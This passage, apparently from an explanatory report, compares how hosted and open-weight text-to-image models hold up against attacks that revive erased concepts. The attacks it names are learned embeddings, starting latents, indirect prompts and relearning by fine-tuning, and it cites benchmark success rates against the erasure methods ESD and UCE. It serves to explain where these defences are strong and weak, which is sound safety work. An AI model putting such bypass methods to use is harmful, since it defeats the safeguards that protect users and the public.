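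How much this difference matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that hosts a model can prevent users from fine-tuning it and decide which inputs to accept. In *M-ErasureBench*, embeddings made without access to the erased weights revived the target less often than those made with access, but a stronger variant still succeeded 74.0% of the time against ESD and 54.2% against UCE. A host that accepts only text blocks attacks that use learned embeddings or starting latents. It can also check finished images and run a safeguard such as IRECE or negative guidance that uses a learned embedding instead of words. Indirect prompts remain a problem because they look like any other request.

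A publisher that releases the weights has none of these controls. It can rely only on the edit itself, and users can retrain the model. Li and colleagues found no existing method that guarantees protection against deliberate relearning. They recommend testing a model again after each adaptation, but once the weights are public, that testing is up to whoever adapts the model, who may have no reason to check whether it can draw guns again if they only taught it to draw their dog.
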